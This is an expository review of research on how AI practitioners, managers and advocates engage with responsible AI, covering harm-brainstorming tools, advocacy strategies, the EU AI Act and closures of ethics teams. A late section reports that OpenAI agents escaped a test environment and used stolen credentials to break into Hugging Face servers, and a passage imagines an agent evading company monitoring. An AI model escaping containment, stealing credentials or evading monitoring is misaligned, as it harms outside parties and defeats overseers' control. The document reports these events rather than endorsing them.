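Engineers don't usually decide whether a company adopts a system. For their companion paper, Cowgill and colleagues conducted a survey in January 2020 of about 1,000 American adults with management experience. Participants considered algorithms for hiring and lending that treated men and women, or racial groups, unequally. The existing human process was more unequal in both cases, but the researchers automatically showed that comparison to only a third of participants.

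In the first of two studies, managers who read an opinion article arguing that AI can't escape society's biases recommended the algorithm less strongly than managers who read no article, by 0.28 standard deviations. They were also more worried about lawsuits. Another article, arguing that algorithms may be less biased than people, raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations. A warning about AI bias can therefore lead a company to choose human judgment over an algorithm even when people are more biased. An advocate who wants fairer decisions should ask managers to compare the algorithm's bias with that of human decision-makers.

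The second study tested how much technical presentation matters. The managers read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. One version was in plain text from a sociologist, and the other was from a physicist and repeated the same points in mathematical notation. The mathematical version lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by 0.27 when it was favorable. Widder's interviews suggested that technical-looking work gets more respect, and this experiment shows that the appearance alone can change a recommendation.

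### Tools that suggest harms

Researchers have also built tools that help practitioners think of harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes a planned use of AI and generates examples of how that use could hurt different people. Its designers evaluated it by interviewing responsible-AI researchers, who can judge the quality of the examples but didn't need persuading that harms matter.

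In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test, using a tool of the same name that works inside the program where people write prompts, the instructions for a language model. The tool displays a warning symbol, news reports about similar systems, and an editable list of possible uses, affected people and harms. For a system that detects toxic writing, it suggested that a human resources department might use the system to screen job applicants. One participant then realized that the system could wrongly reject people from underrepresented groups and undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

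The 42 participants, all recruited at Google, first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms an email summarizer might cause. They then examined a toxicity detector using Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a document that combined existing guidance on harms. Finally, they had another ten minutes to list, without help, the harms an article summarizer might cause. People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The count barely changed for the document group (−0.1), so practice probably doesn't explain the gains.

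Participants also changed their approach. At first, most started from technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. Later, more of them started by considering who would use the system and for what.

On average, the seven raters judged the additional harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But they hardly agreed with one another (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings could easily have failed to show a change in quality. Some participants thought it important that students without a math tutoring app might feel left behind, while others objected to counting harm to people who never used the app.

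Wang and colleagues paid the participants and told them to list as many harms as possible. The trial shows that a tool can improve people's ability to find harms when asked, even after they stop using the tool, but not that they would look for harms on an ordinary working day. In an earlier design session, none of the six Google employees without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts. A warning in the program might remind them to, or they might learn to ignore it.

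### Help for teams

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes a summer 2025 trial of AI assistance for groups. Fifty-four people in ten teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams considering each system could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help sorting their ideas.

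| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

The researchers report that teams with AI listed 48 percent more ideas about the chatbot than teams without AI. They listed more than twice as many benefits but only 20 percent more risks. Their members also ended up less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it to a friend. That could be justified if they had found good remedies, but a tool that mainly helps people think of benefits could also reassure them too much. With only three teams on each side, one unusually talkative team could account for much of the difference.

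The kidney teams gained less, perhaps because the subject requires more specialized knowledge. Some participants also became less critical of the tool's suggestions when they were short of time, which is when a product team would be most likely to use it.

Real incidents were more popular here than in the Farsight trial. Some brainstormers found actual cases, such as romance fraud involving chatbots, especially useful. Farsight's users rated its news reports lower than its other features because the reports often seemed irrelevant and took time to read. Several newer tools also draw on documented cases. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one of them, BLIP, which summarizes online articles about the unwanted consequences of technology. The two trials suggest that such a tool needs to find a closely matching case and explain it briefly.

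Impact assessment forms may also help. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams each completed one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot, either a general-purpose one or one that interviewed job applicants. It concludes that such forms can help people imagine and reduce harms. Unlike students, though, many product teams have no one like a teacher to read their answers.

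### Prompts to write better documentation

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried to improve model cards with nudges, small prompts that make a desired action easier without requiring it. They examined public model cards and found a wide gap between what the format's inventors had proposed and what people wrote. They then built a tool that prompts data scientists to complete the card, particularly the sections on ethics, while they develop the model. A laboratory study suggested that the tool could improve the documentation.

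A well-timed prompt can help someone who forgot the ethics section of a model card or didn't know what to put in it. If the prompt appeared whenever the team retrained the model, it could also help keep the card up to date. But an engineer who considers the card pointless can still dismiss the prompt by typing one vague sentence.

### Games and permission to criticize

People may notice a harm and keep quiet because they fear a colleague's reaction. A game might make it easier to speak, since a player can say the cards prompted an awkward question. In the card game *Judgment Call*, teams write imaginary reviews of an AI product from users who liked or disliked it. An engineer who would hesitate to tell her manager that a product invades people's privacy can write a one-star review from a customer who thinks so.

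Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, examined whether a game gives teams this "license to critique." Three corporate teams and one team of activists, whose members already knew one another, played a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. The researchers then asked how the game compared with the teams' usual discussions. Power within the group affected who was willing to criticize, as did ideas about which subjects were in the team's scope.

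The researchers concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly, because what people say in an imaginary situation doesn't easily carry over to real work. Games may instead help people discover which colleagues share their concerns, so that they can act together later. Four teams are too few to show how often this happens, and the study had no comparison group. But its conclusion fits the interviews in which engineers had concerns but lacked the power to resolve them.

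### Attitudes, time, lists and products

These trials measured different outcomes, so a success in one can't make up for a missing measurement in another:

| Trial | Attitude or stated choice | Time spent | Harms listed | Product | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues, engineers | Not reported | More hours with better data | Not reported | Less bias with better data | End of one assignment |
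| McNamara and colleagues | No detectable change | Not an outcome | Not reported | Not reported | Same questionnaire |
| Román Almánzar and colleagues | Intentions differed by 0.64 points | Not an outcome | Not reported | Not reported | Same questionnaire |
| Wang and colleagues | More attention to users | Limited by the researchers | 2.4 to 3.0 more | Not reported | Same session |
| Nahar and colleagues | More reflection | More minutes | More categories | Changes reported by a few participants | About two months later |

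None of the trials in the table establishes a lasting change in a real product. Only the experiment with 400 engineers examined the models people had built, and those models were never put into use. Only the sticky-story experiment had a later follow-up, which relied on nine people's own accounts.

To find out whether a reminder's effect lasts, researchers could give the engineers from the experiment a new assignment three months later. Older workers would be missing from the data, and the engineers would get no reminder and no reward for noticing. If those who had received the original reminder checked for missing groups more often than the others, the reminder would have left them with a habit that didn't depend on a grade.

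## How colleagues, customers and rules bring people in

Practitioners hear about responsible AI (RAI) more often from colleagues who keep raising it in meetings, or from lawyers who have a deadline to meet, than through experiments, which they rarely take part in. The evidence on how colleagues and lawyers persuade them is mostly interviews and small surveys, but it comes from real workplaces.

### Fourteen ways to persuade a colleague

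Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who described themselves as advocates of RAI. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. Only eight of the 22 had RAI in their job descriptions. Six volunteered for formal tasks such as training product teams, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their ordinary work. The researchers identified 14 strategies that the advocates used against five obstacles:

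| Obstacle | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about RAI | Speak up in meetings; give real or personal examples; adapt the message to the audience |
| They don't see how it applies to their case | Show its business value; point to existing policy; build on values the team already holds |
| They see advocates as opponents | Act as a partner; show that goals align; avoid the term "RAI"; talk through future scenarios |
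| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Consult people with different expertise; put the concern in a short, specific document |
| Nobody is sure how to fix it | Accept partial improvements; draw on a network of allies |

Some teams already do RAI work under another name. One advocate told a product team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was an RAI measure, because it protected privacy. Pointing this out makes RAI work look less like an extra burden. It could also persuade the team that no work is left, so the advocate might then ask what the AI does with emails that nobody marked confidential.

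Another strategy is to present RAI as part of making a good product. One interviewee argued that users care about the thought a company puts into its products, which gives careful companies an advantage. Another began work with a new team by saying, "I'm not here to block you." Teams may need that reassurance, since a third advocate had heard of people avoiding a decision because "the RAI people will not be happy."

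Some advocates avoid the term "responsible AI" (RAI). A user-experience (UX) researcher talked to a product team about "good UX" instead. Another advocate had met people who put more effort into campaigning against an RAI exercise than the exercise would have taken. With such groups, this advocate left out the RAI vocabulary, asked them to imagine three things happening a year from now, and discussed how to reduce the risk.

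Advocates at companies with an RAI policy can also hold it in reserve. One compared the policy to a hammer, which people can swing at everything or use to tap a nail gently until it sticks. Gentle persuasion probably works better when everyone knows the policy is there. Another interviewee described a review committee that sets a minimum standard a product must meet before it ships. A polite request is harder to ignore when such a committee will review the product later.

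These accounts show what advocates do, but they are weaker evidence that it works. The advocates judged their own success, and Duran and colleagues did not interview the people the advocates had tried to persuade. A product manager may have agreed just to end the meeting, without being persuaded. The six interviewees from other organizations described very similar experiences, but they were advocates too. It would help to ask the product teams what they remember of the conversations and to check whether their products changed afterward.

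### Cooperation without the label

An advocate who drops the term "responsible AI" (RAI) may win a team's cooperation without changing its opinion of RAI. Suppose she tells a spam-filter team that the filter blocks wanted messages, such as job offers, 20 times as often for customers who write in Vietnamese as for others, and she calls this a quality bug. Once the engineers fix it, those customers get their messages, whatever the engineers think of RAI.

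An argument about product quality mainly covers harm to users, which may matter on the next project. If the same team builds software that helps landlords choose tenants, the users are the landlords, who may be delighted with a tool that rejects doubtful applicants in seconds. A family that the tool wrongly rejects has no account and leaves no review. Engineers who have learned to look only for unhappy customers will miss that family unless they have also learned to ask whom a system affects.

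Practitioners can learn to ask about people outside the company's customer base without the label. The advocate who asked people to imagine the coming year could easily have led them to think of the rejected family. The sticky-story experiment suggests that people can also learn the label without learning to ask the question, since the Resistor who worked on code generation may have learned little more than a new name for familiar faults. Dropping the label does little damage as long as the advocate keeps asking about people who aren't customers.

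Avoiding the word may also discourage colleagues from raising their own concerns. Duran and colleagues cite research on the "moral mum effect," employees' reluctance to tell others at work that something is unethical. They also cite research that found people speak up more readily when those around them regularly raise ethical issues. If every advocate describes unfairness in UX terms, a junior engineer may never hear anyone at the company call a product unfair. She may then keep quiet about a harm that UX has no term for.

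A sensible compromise is to leave the term out at first and introduce it after the fix. The advocate can then tell the spam-filter team that comparing errors between languages was a fairness test, and that they evidently know how to do one. She could check whether their attitude has changed by seeing if they run the same comparison on the next product when she isn't there.

### Effort, profit, customers and law

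Advocates also have to persuade the managers who control time and money. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners put forward four main motivators:

- reducing the effort that RAI work takes
- protecting long-term profit and the company's reputation
- meeting demand from customers and users
- complying with present and future regulation

These are practitioners' own ideas about what convinces people, so they are better evidence of the arguments in use than of the results.

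Many practitioners argue for RAI on grounds of profit, telling leaders that it keeps customers' trust, strengthens the brand and prevents legal costs. But a company persuaded this way may do only what is profitable. Several studies in the review describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners themselves said that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

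A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose it costs $200,000 to fix the spam filter, and the company expects the fix to keep 500 customers who would otherwise leave, each worth $300:

- Revenue kept: 500 × $300 = $150,000
- Result: $150,000 − $200,000 = a loss of $50,000

With 1,000 such customers, the company would gain $100,000. The harm to each person is the same in both cases, but profit justifies the fix only when the group is large or rich enough. An advocate who has argued only from profit will struggle to object when the company calculates that the fix isn't worth the money and declines to make it.

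Reducing the effort a fix takes can change whether it is worth making. If better tools cut the cost to $100,000, the fix pays for itself even with 500 customers. Practitioners and researchers therefore ask for tools that fit into the normal development process, explain what each metric measures and suggest what to do about a bad result. This is the least controversial of the four motivators, though simplifying a task also makes it easier to complete without thinking.

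Customer demand is more immediate than a promise of long-term profit. In two studies that Deng and colleagues cite, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once companies could see that customers wanted it. A hospital could have the same effect by refusing to buy a bed-planning system until the supplier reports the system's errors for low-income patients. But customers mostly ask for what they need themselves, and a landlord has little reason to ask for anything on behalf of rejected applicants.

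The public's priorities may also differ from those of practitioners. Deng and colleagues describe a survey in which practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined to prioritize safety and privacy. A company that follows demand closely may therefore improve its privacy protections and do less about fairness.

Regulation can protect people who are not customers, including the tenants. Practitioners cite regulation to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business, and they report that this works best in companies where managers already listen to a legal or compliance department.

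### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious test of whether law can make practitioners take RAI seriously. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. At the end of 2026 they stand roughly as follows:

| Level of risk | Example | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Eight practices banned since February 2025; a ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, starts in December 2026 |
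| High | Software that sorts job applications | Main duties start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as surgical robots |
| Limited | A program that generates images | Transparency rules started on August 2, 2026 |
| Minimal or none | A spam filter | No special duties at this level |

Requirements for high-risk systems will include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). On August 2, the EU began enforcing the rules that already applied, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency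 requirements* (2026).

The tiers save effort on harmless products, but they may encourage practitioners to think that RAI doesn't apply to their system. The spam filter would normally fall into the lowest tier, even though it could lose a letter from a court.

The amendments also weakened the duty to teach staff about AI. The original Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. In an earlier draft, the Council of the EU called such a general duty ineffective and proposed shifting the task to national governments and the Commission. The final version keeps the duty on companies but only requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy," not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

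Legislators explained that strict obligations did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. Their explanation is weak evidence that the original duty failed, because it relied partly on the experience of "stakeholders," who presumably included companies that had to comply, and it included no measure of what employees had learned. Even a successful course would mainly improve knowledge rather than attitudes.

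Another amendment makes some RAI work easier. Builders of lower-risk systems may now, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct serious bias. The law explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias. Champions who lacked such data may therefore welcome the change, but it adds no requirement that would prompt Followers to act.

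### Whether mandates produce more than Followers

Followers do RAI work because somebody enforces it, so a mandate produces them almost by definition. It is harder to tell whether any of them go on to think about the harm their systems may cause.

Regulation seems to make people more aware of RAI. Deng and colleagues report consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often mentioned EU rules such as the GDPR. But regulation may not be the only reason, since one study they cite traced German practitioners' attention to equity and privacy partly to national traditions such as workers' councils.

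In early evidence, practitioners' response to the AI Act looks more like compliance than engagement. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey of 15 practitioners, found that they considered the Act highly important, but that most of their organizations were still early in their preparations and relied on manual checklists. Nearly half reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the Act and the GDPR. However, ten hours may be plenty for a harmless product, and a checklist is a reasonable way to start.

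*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked for references to the EU's AI Act on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and applications. It found few, although reports of compliance with the GDPR were common. When developers mentioned the Act while changing their projects, they mostly added compliance statements, disclaimers about limitations or explanations of the law. The study cautions that failing to mention the Act does not prove noncompliance, since companies may handle legal matters elsewhere. A statement of compliance also does not show that anyone tested the system.

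The most detailed evidence comes from a start-up that makes AI for training and supporting industrial workers. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) extracted 14 requirements from the Act and discussed them with the development team in a workshop. The developers described what they already did about each requirement, suggested ways to meet it and decided which suggestions to pursue first.

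The developers' attitude to the law depended on the requirement. They found that some requirements matched what they wanted to do anyway and that their current work already met others, but they saw the rest as administrative overhead. They prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and considered those meant for verification to be box-ticking.

Suppose the hospital must keep a record of every prediction its model makes. An engineer can use the record to find out why the model sent a patient home too early, so she has a reason to keep it accurate, but she may see less point in a document certifying that the record exists. A regulator needs that document because it can't rely on the company's word, and patients benefit if an inspector discovers that half the record is missing. The parts of a law that practitioners find most pointless may be the ones meant to check up on them,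 so regulators would do better to explain whom these parts protect than to drop them just because they are unpopular.

The study covered one company with about ten people in development and related roles, and Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer. None of the company's products counted as high-risk, so its leaders were preparing voluntarily. The results therefore show more about how developers responded to the law's content than about how they respond to being forced to comply. Still, developers probably found it awkward to tell the governance officer that some of the requirements were overhead, which makes their criticism more credible than praise would have been.

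Mandates can also reward companies for appearances. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research showing that American employers responded to antidiscrimination law by setting up formal procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of diligence even where the underlying practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later observed something similar in privacy. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk. The hospital would then report both that the team had assessed fairness and how it had reduced the error for low-income patients.

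None of this research measured the same practitioners before and after a mandate took effect. Many companies prepare for a law before it applies, and the postponement of the high-risk duties has given teams that build recruitment software 16 more months to comply. Researchers could check whether those teams kept testing for bias after the deadline moved, and whether a customer had asked them to.

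The sticky-story experiment hints that rules and persuasion might work together. Its Followers already faced mandatory assessments at work, and vivid stories still seemed to engage them further. A mandate can make an engineer open the assessment form, but she may need a story or a colleague's question before she thinks about what to write in it.

### What persuasion costs the advocates

Besides risking their careers, advocates do a lot of work that may go unnoticed. One told Duran and colleagues about the strain of preparing a plan, often as a volunteer, and then "getting shut down over and over again." Many had chosen RAI out of personal conviction, so the refusals felt personal. None had formal training in negotiation, although it was much of their work.

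Verbal support alone made some advocates more frustrated. One advocate's leaders said they loved responsible AI but left it out of the objectives they used to measure success. Another advocate felt deflated when they realized the company could afford to spend more and chose not to.

Drawing on personal experience can make the work even harder. An advocate who grew up in East Africa had found that personal stories helped colleagues notice cultural gaps. Early in the advocate's career, however, an executive treated a presentation about what customers wanted as an accusation that the technology was racist. The executive "kept bringing it back to race and racism," even though the advocate had refined the business case with managers beforehand.

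Some advocates respond by choosing whom to work with. One had worked with everyone from allies to people who didn't care, found the indifferent ones draining, and decided to concentrate mainly on those who cared. This is a reasonable use of limited time, since an advocate with 20 spare hours could help ten willing teams for two hours each, or spend all 20 on one hostile team and get nowhere. But the hostile team may be building the riskiest product, and the willing teams might have managed without help.

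That choice also affects how much we can learn from the 14 strategies. If advocates avoid the people hardest to persuade, they can truthfully report that a strategy works without ever having tried it on a Resistor.

Duran and colleagues want companies to recognize advocacy as part of people's jobs and reward it. A company could also send paid staff to the teams that volunteers have given up on. But job titles alone won't solve the problem, because interviewees with formal RAI roles also described rejected requests and too few resources. Staff sent to hostile teams will need a budget and some authority over releases.

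## How engagement has risen and fallen since 2018

Practitioners know much more about responsible AI (RAI) than they did in 2018, and more companies have staff and procedures for it. But over the same years, several employers closed their ethics teams, and governments dropped or postponed AI rules.

### Awareness before and after 2022

In studies published from 2019 to 2022, Deng and colleagues found that many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked about them. In later studies, participants could usually say why RAI mattered, even if it wasn't part of their job. In two surveys from 2024, practitioners broadly agreed that their companies had RAI policies, and both survey teams took this as a sign of progress.

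Practice seems to have changed too. In the early studies, some developers found bias "by happenstance" or discussed it in "water cooler conversations." By 2025, many fairness specialists had built regular testing procedures. A 2024 study described fairness testing as "habitual" for some developers, especially when their employers supported them in learning the tools. Some teams had also begun to consider whom a model might harm while still deciding what it should predict.

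This is good evidence that the industry has changed, but weaker evidence that individuals have. About 54 of the 161 studies in the review date from 2019 to 2022 and 107 from later, and almost all of them talked to different people. A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose 90 percent of engineers at companies with an RAI policy have heard of RAI, compared with 30 percent elsewhere, and these shares never change. Researchers interview 50 engineers in 2020 and another 50 in 2024:

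| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers from companies with a policy | 10 | 40 |
| Aware of RAI | 9 | 36 |
| Engineers from other companies | 40 | 10 |
| Aware of RAI | 12 | 3 |
| Total aware | 21 of 50 (42%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

Many engineers may have learned about RAI between the two studies because their companies introduced policies. But the totals would look the same if engineers had learned nothing and the researchers had just happened to recruit from different companies.

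In four of the later studies, practitioners said their awareness had grown since they began working on AI. That is evidence about individuals, but people with five years' experience would probably say the same about most parts of their job. Later participants may also have felt more pressure to give the approved answer, because their employers had publicly committed to RAI.

Awareness of responsible AI has probably still risen. Studies from many countries support this, and some practitioners remember first taking responsible AI seriously when their company announced a policy. The size of the increase is unknown.

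### Twenty-one answers to an old survey

*Technical challenges and perception* (Oldfield, 2023) allows a more direct comparison over time because it repeated the questionnaire that 267 practitioners had answered for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, a 2019 conference paper. Deng and colleagues date Oldfield's survey to 2024 and cite it as evidence of the later rise in awareness. But Oldfield collected the answers in about 2021 and submitted the paper in September 2022, so the survey belongs to the period that Deng and colleagues associate with low awareness.

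Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly, but only 21 answered. About nine of them (45 percent) said they prioritized fairness, a larger share than in the original survey. Oldfield thought this could indicate "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness." But with so few respondents, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. Oldfield ran no statistical tests and warned that the answers don't apply to practitioners in general.

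The original survey also reached many more people at very large companies, while half of Oldfield's respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees. In the original survey, 71 percent wanted tools to help them understand the side effects of a fairness fix, compared with 11 percent of Oldfield's respondents. Interest is unlikely to have fallen that far in about two years, so the gap probably reflects differences in who answered.

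Even if the results are accurate, they don't all show progress. More of Oldfield's respondents controlled how their data were collected, but a smaller share considered fairness at that stage. About 30 percent of respondents monitored fairness with metrics in both surveys, so people can apparently give fairness a higher priority without measuring it more often.

Oldfield attributes the new interest mainly to fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents wanted to avoid breaking the law and 58 percent wanted to avoid a public-relations disaster. However, 60 percent cited ethical responsibility and 95 percent wanted to improve their products, so their motives seem mixed. The ethical answers are more flattering to respondents, which is a reason to give them less weight.

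Some practitioners refused to take the survey because they thought their employers might disapprove, but they were willing to answer similar questions in Oldfield's second survey, about perceptions of AI in general. If people who fear their employers' disapproval are less likely to respond, surveys will tend to make workplaces look more supportive than they are.

### Interviews in 2020 and 2023

Interviewing the same people twice avoids comparing different groups. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues write in their review that the second round was with "the same 26 practitioners" as the first, which doesn't match the 43 interviews. The numbers would fit if 26 people took part in both rounds and another 17 joined in 2023, but Vaast's summary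 of the study gives only the number of interviews, so the figure of 26 comes only from the review.

Deng and colleagues report that the developers, regardless of their own experience with RAI, thought people had come to treat AI ethics as a more important issue. Their view of the field had changed, but a developer can believe that the industry takes ethics more seriously without changing how she works.

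There are other reasons for caution. If 26 people returned, they were at most about half of the original group. Developers who had left AI or grown tired of discussing ethics were probably less likely to agree to a second interview. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds, in November 2022, and the publicity gave developers a new reason to think about ethics even if nothing had changed at their own company.

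Vaast focused mainly on moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Greater awareness may make such decisions harder. Suppose an engineer learns that the hospital model underestimates how long low-income patients will stay. If she delays the release, the hospital keeps its old scheduling method, which may be worse for everyone. She could be less sure of what to do than a colleague who never looked for the problem. A survey of how confident she felt about ethics would not show how engaged she had become.

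### Students who came to care less

Better evidence about changes in individuals comes from engineering education, and it shows a decline. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech (2014) surveyed students at four American colleges repeatedly during their degrees. Glessmer (2025), summarizing the research, reports that Cech surveyed 326 students and followed some of them into their working lives.

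Cech asked students about professional and ethical responsibility, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. They left college less committed to public welfare than when they arrived. Cech found no sign that this commitment returned among those who took engineering jobs.

A single bad curriculum is unlikely to explain the decline, because the colleges were a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers article *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014). *Linking personal professional social responsibility* notes that the decline occurred regardless of students' gender, race or family income.

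Cech blames a culture with three elements. The first is depoliticization, the idea that engineers should keep social and political questions out of their work. The second is a sharp division between technical and social skills, with less respect for the social ones. Widder heard something similar from AI developers who ranked ethics paperwork well below building systems. The third is the belief that success reflects talent and effort alone. An engineer who believes this may see no reason to ask why a model gives one group of applicants lower scores.

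The students generally thought their programs treated ethics and social issues as less central than mathematics and science. Cech found that students' beliefs were related to what their programs emphasized, but this doesn't prove that the programs caused the change. A student who has lost interest in ethics may also remember less of what a professor said about it.

Cech's study shows that people can become less engaged while they gain technical skill, and some of the students in it may now be managing product teams. It can't show that practitioners' engagement has fallen since 2018, because it wasn't about AI and was published four years before the period that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

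In slides based on the study, Cech finds the programs' influence encouraging and recommends including ethics in "purely technical" courses. Cech and Cynthia Finelli, who studies engineering education, later surveyed practicing engineers in the United States. Nearly a third said they had never been trained in their responsibility for public welfare. Those trained in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on a concern. Training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference.

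If that pattern holds for AI, companies may be relying too much on short courses for people whose habits are already set. But Cech and Finelli didn't assign anyone to training in their survey, and people who care about public welfare may be more likely to choose or remember an ethics class.

### Closed teams and changed names

Training is also less useful if the experts who could help people apply it have left. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The team had published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored white people over Black people. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had worked with Rakova and colleagues on their study of how employers reward RAI work.

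In early 2023, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members at its largest and had created the card game *Judgment Call*. Meta broke up its responsible-AI team later that year and moved most of the members to generative AI.

These closures don't show that the companies abandoned RAI altogether. Microsoft kept its central RAI office and still had hundreds of employees doing the work. Moving specialists into product teams, as Meta did, can help because they may hear about a project while there is still time to change it. But they also come to depend on managers who want the product released, so they may be less able to object even if the company employs as many of them as before.

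The closures may also distort the research on awareness. Researchers studying RAI practice in 2024 will mostly find people at companies that still have a program. An engineer whose ethics team disappeared in 2022 may have no one left to forward an invitation to take part in a study. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so their review can hardly have captured the effects of more recent changes.

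Governments also changed direction. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The following month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026, the EU postponed some duties under its AI Act and weakened others.

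Giving responsible-AI (RAI) work a new name doesn't change what engineers do each day. But many practitioners learned about RAI from company policies and public discussion, and if these move on to other subjects, new employees may hear less about fairness. People who already know about RAI are unlikely to forget it, so awareness could stay high for years after employers reduce their support.

Employees can change a company's AI policy, but they may have to keep defending the change. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Their protest helped persuade Google not to renew the contract and to publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google removed that promise in February 2025.

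### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 raised the question of whether even safety specialists can speak freely. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

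OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said they had violated protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement after the researchers published a letter to its safety oversight bodies.

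The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

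In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they worry that the dismissals, and the company's statements about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They describe an earlier culture in which employees could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts. They argue that if employees can now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they have to guess what is allowed.

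Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that works with outside evaluators needs rules about confidential information, and someone with good intentions can break them. A company can also enforce its rules more strictly against people who cause trouble. Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the dispute, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle it.

The researchers' fear about their colleagues is plausible but unproven. They don't say how many people have become more cautious, and frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage employees who don't know what the three did wrong. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent can avoid the company's monitoring and wants to show METR the logs. If she doesn't know which details she may share, the safest choice for her career is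 to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules for its staff on what they may tell an evaluator and whom to ask when unsure.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni were specialists with authority and contacts, unlike most practitioners who have to fill in an impact assessment. An engineer on an ordinary product team may never need to speak to an outside evaluator, but he may well conclude that if a safety expert can lose a job for doing so, raising a smaller problem isn't worth the trouble.

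### What a petition can show

Some evidence from 2026 points to stronger engagement. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the pace of automated AI development. That is about a third of the 1,171 total signatures, if both counts come from the same time.

Signing such a petition takes more commitment than agreeing with a survey question, because what it requests could slow down the signer's own employer. But signing still takes only a few minutes, and people who worry about automated AI research don't necessarily check whether a lending model treats women fairly. A single petition also can't show a trend, since there is no earlier version to compare it with.

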